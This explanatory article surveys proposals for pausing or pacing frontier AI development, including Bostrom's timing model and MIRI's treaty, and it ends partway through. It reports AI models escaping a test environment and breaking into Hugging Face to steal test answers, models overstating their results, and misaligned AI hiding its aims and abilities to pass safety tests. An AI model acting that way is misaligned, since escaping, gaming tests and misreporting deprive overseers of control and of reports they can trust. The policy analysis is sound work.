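# Staged pauses and redirection of frontier AI development

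## What staged pauses are and why they are proposed

In a staged pause, AI developers stop making their strongest systems stronger, resume under limits, and stop at least once more before going further. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, describes one detailed version. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to halt frontier research for a time. Early in the 2030s, companies resume training new systems in data centres that both governments monitor, below a capability limit that the two governments raise together. Around the middle of the decade, once AI has roughly matched the best human experts, companies pause again and use those systems to work on the safety problems that stronger ones would bring. Development then resumes, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every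 cognitive task, arrives around 2040. *AI 2040* presents this course as a recommendation and includes dates because the scenario format requires them.

### How AI becomes more capable

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text, images and practice tasks through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers improve. Inference is running the finished model, for example to serve a paying customer. Training and inference both need compute (chips, data centres and electricity), and they can use much of the same compute. A company that has to stop training can therefore use its data centres for inference and keep earning money. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, relies on this. The government would order companies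 to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would create a pause, a period in which nobody may make a frontier model more capable.

Capability also depends on data and on algorithms, the methods by which developers build and train models. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. AI models now generate some of the data, in the form of practice problems and worked answers for later models to learn from. Limiting one input does not limit the others. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could stockpile generated data before an inference-only rule takes effect, and that human researchers would keep making models cheaper to run under the rule. Any fixed limit on hardware also becomes less effective over time. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the 2040 scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that a system which needs a data centre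 the size of a city today may later need only the equipment of a university.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes misalignment as a divergence from those goals that may not show until a system gains more autonomy or ability. Nolan also recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a test of hacking skill in a closed environment, two of its models found an unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Good behaviour in tests is also limited evidence of how a system will behave in use. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind says of AI systems, in a comment reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being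 Able to Pace* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi): "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

People who propose pauses see them as urgent because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, told a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that the process has begun, though nobody has yet automated all of AI research. Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code by June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). As long as people devise the experiments and interpret the results, their speed limits how quickly new models can be developed. If models take over those steps, each generation can help produce the next one faster,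 but legislatures and treaty conferences do not speed up to match.

No one knows how short the time might become. In one example, the AI Futures Project assumes that takeoff, the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that surpasses top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, lasts a year and a half at full speed. The group says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed. On that timeline, a government that started drafting rules only when takeoff began would have to draft, pass and enforce them within eighteen months.

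### Pauses, pacing, bans and sequences

A single pause has one start and one end. The best-known proposal for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. Pacing means slowing capability progress without necessarily stopping it. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as control over when AI above a given capability level appears, in one country or worldwide.

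An indefinite ban has no end date, though it often has a condition for lifting it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, another initiative of the Future of Life Institute, would ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would likewise ban superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

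A staged sequence is a series of periods, or stages, each with its own limits, along with rules for moving from one stage to the next. A limit may be a capability ceiling, which is the highest level of capability the parties permit in that stage. A relaxation condition is whatever must happen before the parties loosen a limit.

A full sequence of staged pauses, like the one in *AI 2040*, differs from a conditional ban by letting AI grow more capable partway through, before anyone has solved alignment. It does so on the expectation that the parties can stop AI development again. The difference can look slight because, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out, most proposals for limiting AI would eventually lift the limits, since broad restrictions block AI's benefits as well as its risks. That paper recommends a fixed period of restriction, followed by a set of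 conditions for safe development, which a new organisation founded at the outset would write.

### Why stages, and the main objection

Nobody knows at which level of capability the serious danger begins. A pause may therefore come too early, when models are too weak to reveal the problem or help with it, or too late to be useful. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in the takeoff period, when haste is most dangerous and AI is capable enough to help with alignment and governance. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless, since a year's pause at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have changed nothing. After seeing how much AI agents now speed up the best alignment researchers, the commenter came to think that six extra months might decide the outcome. This is a reason to keep a second pause in reserve rather than use up all the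 available patience on one early pause. However, the argument depends heavily on near-human AI doing honest safety research, which a misaligned model might not do.

Stages also give the parties time to build verification, the means of checking that everyone keeps to the limits, before they have to rely on it. Blunt limits need less verification. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a simple halt on its own companies today with little setup time, whereas a cap on the risk each company may run would take much more preparation and require outside assessors with the access of an employee. Verification is harder between rival countries. Alexander estimates that the technology for monitoring what happens inside a foreign data centre is one to two years away. The parties can start with the limit that is easiest to check and use the time to build the tools that finer limits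 require.

Political support may also come in stages. In *AI 2040*, almost nothing important happens before the deal with China, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he possibly regrets this. He now thinks serious American rules should come first and would make China more likely to sign. Those he calls China hawks want no domestic limits until China accepts the same ones. Kokotajlo's group adds that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Both positions are guesses about how governments will behave.

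The main objection to stages is that each one adds a point where the plan can fail, because someone has to decide whether the condition for moving on has been met. The parties may loosen the limit too soon, or one may refuse to loosen it and another may leave the agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has four such decisions and each has a 90% chance of going as intended. If the chances are independent, the whole plan has a 66% chance (0.9⁴), compared with 90% for a plan with one decision. Independence is doubtful, since parties that have cooperated through two stages may find the third easier. Even so, more stages create more opportunities for disputes and lobbying. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press whoever assesses their risk to find it low.

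More stages usually take more years, which gives an agreement more time to collapse. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Delay also helps covert projects, in which one party hides its AI development from the others. An indefinite ban would face the same problems, so they count against a long sequence of stages mainly when the alternative is one short pause.

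### From the 2023 letter to *Pacing the Frontier*

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, dated its letter 22 March 2023. Fortune (2023) counted Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among more than 1,100 early signers, and the total later reached 31,810. The signers wanted all laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If companies did not act quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published by the institute, explains that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

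The letter already included some redirection, which means moving compute, researchers or money from capability work to other uses. Developers would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts, and would shift their research towards making existing systems safer and more reliable. The signatories called for a pause of at least six months, but they did not make its end depend on whether the protocols worked or specify what would happen afterwards. No leading developer announced a halt in response.

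Later proposals based pauses on tests rather than the letter's set timetable. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tied pauses to evaluations for dangerous capabilities, which earlier calls for a moratorium had not done. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The Statement on Superintelligence, which sets conditions instead of a date, came out on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 signatures, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. Plans with explicit phases appeared over the same years, including *A Narrow Path* in 2024 and later *AI 2040*.

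In 2026, AI companies themselves began discussing pauses. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

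The statement's signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and there is no way yet to slow everyone down together. So the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governmental tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

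They do not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. They also do not specify at what capability level pacing should start, how long it should last or which agency should run it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one later, backed by a third party.

The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A copy of the list saved that evening by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the 1,134 signers, 267 were anonymous. By 2 August, the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Senior signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao,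 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

The signers are a small part of the workforce. Mowshowitz reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, which puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic, 3.3% of OpenAI and 1.9% of Google DeepMind. They also disagree about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI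 thinks survival depends on slowing the race.

Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and necessary to get so many signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the signatures were not worth that compromise. He argues that if experts disagreed about the safety of a bridge as widely as they do about AI, the bridge would close at once. The signatures are good evidence that people inside the companies want a way to slow or stop development, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on when to use it. Within weeks, Amodei went further in an essay urging companies to slow frontier development, and other major developers backed the call, White reported in mid-September in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

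## Deciding when the first pause should begin

A first pause can begin now, while AI research still depends heavily on people, or later, close to the level of capability at which developers might lose control. Pausing early is safer if nobody can tell when that level is approaching. But if safety research achieves far more once stronger models exist, a later pause of the same length is more useful. The choice is hard because both conditions may hold at once.

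### The case for stopping early

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes how AI went in five years from systems that could not hold a conversation to systems that solve hard exam questions. It calls the distance to automated AI research unclear and cites independent experts whose median forecasts range from 2028 to 2033. A forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before the median date as after it, so a government that scheduled its pause for that date would, by that forecast, have an even chance of pausing too late.

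Governments could begin the first pause when models reach a stated capability rather than on a set date. Unlike an immediate pause, this plan needs tests that detect the capability in time. It also needs officials who still care about the result when it arrives and companies that can stop within weeks.

Institutions also take time to build. If the technology for monitoring foreign data centres takes one to two years to develop, as Alexander estimates, engineers who started at the beginning of an eighteen-month takeoff would finish between six months before it ended and six months after.

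Pausing too early is also easier to correct than pausing too late. A government can end a premature pause and let companies resume, having lost money, time and some public patience. If it waits too long, it may face a system that has already escaped its developers' control.

These are good reasons to prepare early but weaker reasons to stop early. Nobody could locate the dangerous level in 2019 or 2023 either, so the same argument would have justified a halt in both years. It is persuasive only with some evidence that current models are close to that level. It also doesn't help a government decide when to resume, because a year of studying today's models may not make the dangerous level any easier to locate.

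### The case for stopping late

Safety researchers need AI systems to study, and what they learn from one kind may not apply to the next. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. During a long halt before then, safety researchers would have spent years studying systems that developers were about to abandon. Capable models can also do some of the safety research, which is why *AI 2040* delays its second pause until late in the takeoff period.

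Nobody knows how much more a month of pause achieves when it comes late rather than early. The economist Li Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. The argument for waiting therefore rests on assumptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), has worked out the consequences of one set of assumptions in the most detail.

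### Bostrom's model

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and he starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. He supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to hold everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, average remaining life is 1 divided by 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

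(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 0.97. By this calculation, a launch lengthens the average life if the risk of extinction is below about 97%.

That result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the same inequality would put the limit at 33%. The condition also compares launching now with never launching, and people who propose pauses mostly want something in between.

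Bostrom's next model therefore lets the launch wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting has a cost, because people go on dying of ordinary causes at a rate he sets at 1 in 40 a year. It pays to wait as long as the yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe outweighs those deaths. Solving for the point where the two balance gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and r is the speed of safety progress. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and p* is about 19%. The best wait is then a little over nine years if the starting risk is 50%, and about eight months if it is 20%. If research instead halves the risk every year, p* falls to about 3%.

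A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic, so Bostrom divides time into two phases. Phase 1 runs until artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately leaves loose, is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and large-scale deployment. He expects safety progress to speed up sharply at the start of phase 2, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their own work, and then to slow as they run out of easy problems.

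For the burst, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes risk at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. At these rates, the first 16 months remove about 48% of the risk, which would take more than twelve years at a steady 5% a year. Bostrom also discounts the future at 3% a year, counts life after a successful launch as twice as good as life now, and assumes people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives.

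The table gives the best length of pause after AGI in five of the eight cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The percentages in the last four columns are the risk of catastrophe if someone could launch AGI today.

| Years until AGI | Safety progress before AGI | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 5% a year | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
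| 5 | 10% a year | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 10 | 5% a year | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 10% a year | no pause | no pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Most of these pauses last months or a few years, which Bostrom treats as the main finding. But many of the lengths match the points at which he assumed that safety progress would slow down: 0.3 years (3.6 months), 1.3 years and 6.3 years. Across all eight cases and seven levels of risk, 44 combinations call for some pause, and in 32 of them the pause ends exactly at one of those points. The model is good evidence that a pause should last as long as the burst of safety progress does, but it can't be used to predict how long the burst will last or whether there will be one.

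Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can speed up phase 1, and the argument for pausing late then becomes an argument for hurrying. Suppose AGI is ten years away, today's risk is 20% and safety research removes 5% of it a year. The best plan is then to get AGI immediately, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of the riskier cases, the advantage of hurrying disappears. With AGI five years away and a risk of 80%, the best launch date is no earlier than it would have been without hurrying.

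In a further version, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is and runs a safety test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time, so the tests can identify a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even these weak tests improve the outcome, sometimes by lengthening the wait and sometimes by shortening it. In one case, the average wait rises from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. In another, the wait falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years. Bostrom concludes that a rule for responding to evidence is better than any date fixed in advance, provided the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

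Bostrom's main model makes the simplifying assumption that all the danger from AI arrives at launch, which favours a late pause. Under that assumption, the only harm from holding a finished AGI in a laboratory for a year is the ordinary deaths during that year. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had deployed them. Bostrom partly allows for danger before launch with a version in which near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous and the death rate doubles during the pause, which modestly shortens the best pause. That version treats the danger only as a higher death rate and does not cover the possibility that the system under study escapes and ends the pause for everyone.

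### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom calls the paper's attitude accelerationist. He objects that it gives no weight to future generations, or to most of what living people want besides long and pleasant lives, such as a future for humanity after them. His main objection is that it never mentions consent. He thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree may be too much, since that would amount to a ban, but he considers the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum before anyone builds superintelligence.

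In Bostrom's simple timing model, even a modest concern for future generations can more than double the wait before launch. If the initial risk is 50% and safety progress cuts it by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the remaining risk is 32%. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 22 years, and the risk at launch would be 16%.

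Critics also object that the go/no-go condition treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 more years for the survivors. This follows from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk figure to stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about humanity continuing should prefer it, because some people are certain to survive. Critics take this as a sign that the condition is no guide to what people should accept.

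Bostrom answers most of these objections in replies published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He says he would not defend the narrow view as correct, or as his own view all things considered. He regards it as one component of a more complicated ethics and thinks it worth knowing what each component implies. On consent, he separates how a choice would affect various people's interests from who should make it. He answers the objection about the distribution of deaths by saying that the 97% figure marks only the point below which average life expectancy rises, and was never meant as an acceptable level of risk. He adds that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same, and that a lottery produces very unequal outcomes even when everyone has the same chance.

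The replies are a fair defence of the analysis, but they leave the go/no-go condition with little bearing on policy. The argument for a late pause is more robust, because it depends on when safety research is most productive and not on whose lives count. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would still want to pause during the burst, if it comes, and would stay paused for longer. The advice to hurry towards AGI is more fragile, because much of the reason for hurrying is that people alive today are dying in the meantime.

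### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, but does not estimate how likely any of them is. Three of them directly concern timing.

If companies keep building data centres during a pause on training stronger models, they will have far more hardware when it ends, and progress may then be faster and more dangerous than if there had been no pause. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its speed. A one-year pause would therefore leave research running about twice as fast as before, while a one-month pause would add only about 12% to the compute. Better algorithms can also accumulate, as researchers think of improvements they are not yet allowed to use. This objection applies most strongly to a long early pause with no limit on construction, and much less to a short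 pause or one that puts the new hardware to other uses.

A pause can also use up a lead. A developer that is ahead can stop for as long as its lead lasts without falling behind. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, since no new authority has to enforce it and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the gap between the top developers at only a few months. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing, because progress is harder without an advancing frontier to copy. If the leader pauses for three of those months while its models are too weak for it to learn much from them, it has three fewer months for a later pause. An agreement that also binds the rival prevents most of this loss.

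The last resource is political will. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, those who called for it lose credibility, and people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse the next one. This was a strong argument against the six-month pause proposed in 2023, when models could do little AI research and had caused few serious incidents. It is less convincing now, after a year in which the companies themselves have asked for a way to slow down.

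Bostrom also worries about the opposite failure, in which a short moratorium becomes a permanent ban without anyone deciding it should. Each time a launch date arrives, those in charge find a reason to postpone. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, and that a single international body with wide discretion over timing would be the most prone to it. The risk of a permanent ban is a reason to prefer a pause with a fixed end, though people who fear that governments will resume too soon have reason to oppose a fixed end.

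### The case for no pause

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 5 million a month and 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a pause that delayed it would let them continue. The delay would do the most harm to people who are old, sick or poor, since they have the least time to wait and the most to gain. A pause could also cause a recession, and the world would remain exposed to wars and engineered diseases that more advanced AI might help prevent. Some opponents call an enforced pause a harm in itself, like dragging a surgeon away from a patient.

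The death figures are an upper limit on the number of deaths a delay would cause. Many of those people would die even without a delay, because treatments developed after a successful launch would take time to go through trials and reach billions of patients. Bostrom makes this point about the medicine that near-AGI systems might produce, though in his main models the death rate drops at launch. Laboratories and hospitals would also keep using existing models during a pause on frontier training, so medicine would continue to improve, but more slowly.

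The best length of pause depends on how much medicine improves in the meantime. If AGI is available immediately and the risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If ordinary medicine had already cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, it would be 6.3 years, or almost 15 with a lower discount rate. Critics complain that Bostrom treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely such progress is without superintelligence. An estimate would affect the result more than several of the refinements he includes.

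The case for no pause depends on the level of risk. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, pausing is not worthwhile in any of Bostrom's eight main cases. At 5%, a pause of some weeks or months is best in most of them, even though his method gives no weight to future generations. Opponents can consistently reject any pause if they put the risk well below 1%, but if they accept 5% or more, they need another reason, such as doubt that the burst of safety progress would happen or that governments could carry out a pause competently.

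### A trigger agreed in advance

If a pause should come late but nobody can forecast the date, governments can agree in advance on what will trigger it. In *Idea*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) sketches one such trigger: the start of what he calls the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI makes technology advance far faster than before. A panel of leading experts would decide when the explosion has begun. The United States would commit in advance to stopping frontier development for one month after that decision, and would use the month to hold an international convention.

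Technical benchmarks for AI, measures of investment in AI, and macroeconomic statistics would guide the panel's experts without binding them. MacAskill wants the threshold early enough that AI does not yet pose a serious risk of taking over and no country has become far more powerful than the rest. He also wants it late enough that politicians can see the explosion coming within their time in office, and that AI can help the delegates think. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The convention would draft treaties on further AI development and on other matters that rapid technological change would make urgent, including new weapons, claims to resources in space, and protecting democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

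The proposal turns a gradual process into an event with a date, and politicians and the public respond more readily to events. A country with a lead of several months could also pause for one month without losing its lead. Delegates could extend the pause if they ran out of time. Knowing that the convention was coming, research institutes would have a reason to draft the treaties beforehand.

A month is very little time for diplomacy, though. MacAskill's plan suits a takeoff that lasts from several months to a few years. If the takeoff lasted only weeks, the intelligence explosion could be well under way before the delegates met, unless the pause began automatically with the panel's declaration. If it lasted decades, governments could manage it through ordinary politics. The month would also give countries that are behind more time to steal models, and a leading country close to overwhelming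 power might see no reason to stop or to keep its promises afterwards. MacAskill answers that a convention would make theft, sabotage and attack by rivals less likely, which would benefit even a country that expects to win. That benefit depends on rivals believing that the leading country will honour what it signs.

The panel could also get it wrong. It might declare an explosion because a benchmark score jumped, even though research had not sped up. Or governments might wait for a declaration that never comes and neglect dangers that build up slowly.

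### Whether the trigger would have fired in 2026

The most important indicator here is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the companies' own evidence on this conflicts. Claude's share of Anthropic's internal code had passed 80% by June, which taken alone suggests that a threshold has already been crossed.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code too, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organisational investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called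 recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts may cover different months or rest on different meanings of the term, and a panel would have had to ask for the underlying data to find out.

Epoch AI, an independent research group, tested whether models can come up with new ideas, which is the harder part of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already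 been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of originality.

AI could write most of the code while research speeds up only modestly. Suppose that coding takes half the time in a research project and that AI does 80% of the coding instantly. The project still takes 60% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and the time people spend checking the AI's work reduces that further. If AI did 90% of the whole project instantly, the speed-up would be tenfold. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. A trigger based on the share of code that AI writes would therefore fire early, while one based on measured research speed might not fire for years, and then fire with little time left.

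On this evidence, the wording of the threshold would have mattered more than the choice of experts. A panel that required a measured speed-up would probably not have declared the threshold crossed in October. By the end of November, it would have had reason to investigate, and its members might have disagreed. A panel using MacAskill's broader description, which requires only that an explosion be visibly and potentially very near, could have defended declaring the threshold crossed as early as the summer.

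Almost all the evidence about research speed also comes from the companies that the declaration would stop, and they publish it when they choose. A panel could reduce that dependence by requiring every company to time the same fixed set of research projects, with and without AI help, every few months. Epoch's experiment shows that outsiders can run part of this exercise, but only on models that the public can already use, and unreleased models would matter most to the panel.

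## Choosing the stages and their order

A trigger determines when the first pause begins, but not what happens afterward. Four published designs put the later stages in different orders. In one, companies keep developing AI and stop each time a model fails a safety test. Two others aim for a halt that could last for decades. The fourth, which *AI 2040* recommends, allows several years of development between two pauses. The designs differ mainly because they are based on different views of how long an international agreement can last and whether people could rely on near-human AI to help make stronger AI safe.

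### Stopping whenever a model fails a test

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a cycle of five steps. Developers first test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models. During the pause, the first developer isolates the failed model, protects it from theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes when the model passes a new set of tests.

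The pauses in this design have no fixed length, and the cycle has no final stage. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the tests for resuming should be harder and more varied than the tests that triggered the pause. Otherwise a developer could train a model to score just below the danger threshold and resume work.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the cycle. In the weakest, companies promise nothing and face only public pressure to publish their test results and stop when the results are bad. In the second, developers sign a contract with penalties for breaking it. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, which runs the tests, tells the other developers about a failure and decides when work can resume. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and pauses, and a regulator makes the decisions. They find the shared auditor the most promising for now, since companies might accept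 it, and want the legal version eventually. Under the contract, a developer with a very profitable model can pay the penalty and keep going. The contract may also break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, though using an auditor as an intermediary would reduce that problem.

The cycle's main advantage is that each pause begins when researchers have a dangerous model to study. The cycle also gives companies a reason to share safety research, because one company's failure stops the others too. But a company could abuse this rule by raising a false alarm, either to protect its lead or to catch up with its rivals.

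OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in resembled the second step of the cycle. The third step would have required other companies to stop work on similar models, and someone would have had to decide which models counted as similar. Alaga and Schuett leave open how to measure similarity and how dangerous a capability must be before it triggers a pause.

The design also relies on tests that detect the danger. But a misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide its aims until it no longer needs to, as Kokotajlo explained in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). A model that also hid its abilities would pass the tests, and the cycle would never start.

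### Halting for decades

*A Narrow Path* (2024) begins with a long halt. It argues that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, so anyone who built it would risk human extinction. In Phase 0, Safety, countries immediately create institutions and pass laws to prevent the development of AI that people cannot control. In Phase 1, Stability, they build international institutions so that rivalry between states, or a rogue developer, does not undo those measures. Phase 2, Flourishing, begins once rogue development has stopped and the international system is stable. Researchers then develop a science of measuring intelligence and methods for engineering AI that is safe by design, so that people can build powerful AI and keep control of it.

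*A Narrow Path* proposes Phase 0 measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. This is how long the protection should last, not a date for resuming development. Countries can pass their own laws without waiting for a treaty, and the 20 years give diplomats time to build institutions that outlast any one government. The plan therefore depends on national laws holding for some years before strong international ones exist.

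MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposed a similar halt in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, as well as research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing models. Developers could do smaller training runs, some only with approval, and keep working on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The agreement has no end date, and its members would review it every three years.

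The team gives two reasons for a halt that might last decades. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. Even if alignment proved easy, governments would need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. An agreement designed to last decades can also end early if leaders decide a shorter halt is enough.

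An appendix describes how governments might reach the halt in stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they start tracking chips and research.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports every year on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before major training runs.
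3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to check what each other's chips are doing.
4. The halt takes effect.
5. Governments direct research towards the problems that make superintelligence unsafe, starting with alignment.
6. Governments put the solutions into practice, and developers build superintelligence.

The team calls this a hypothetical path, not a recommendation, and gives no dates for the stages. The order follows that of earlier arms control, in which rivals usually exchanged information before they accepted limits. It also lets governments act before they have the political will for a halt. The team thinks the full agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but sees no prospect that they will.

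The appendix is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. During the first three stages, companies may train models of any size as long as the governments notify each other of major training runs. Yet MIRI's team argues elsewhere in the paper that governments must stop training before anyone has produced a dangerous system. If a model can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research simply by running, limits on training no longer contain it, and inspectors have to monitor what every large data centre uses its models for. Three stages of diplomacy could easily take longer than the time available. If the danger is close, governments would have to stop training first and develop ways to verify compliance during the halt.

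### Developing to a ceiling between two pauses

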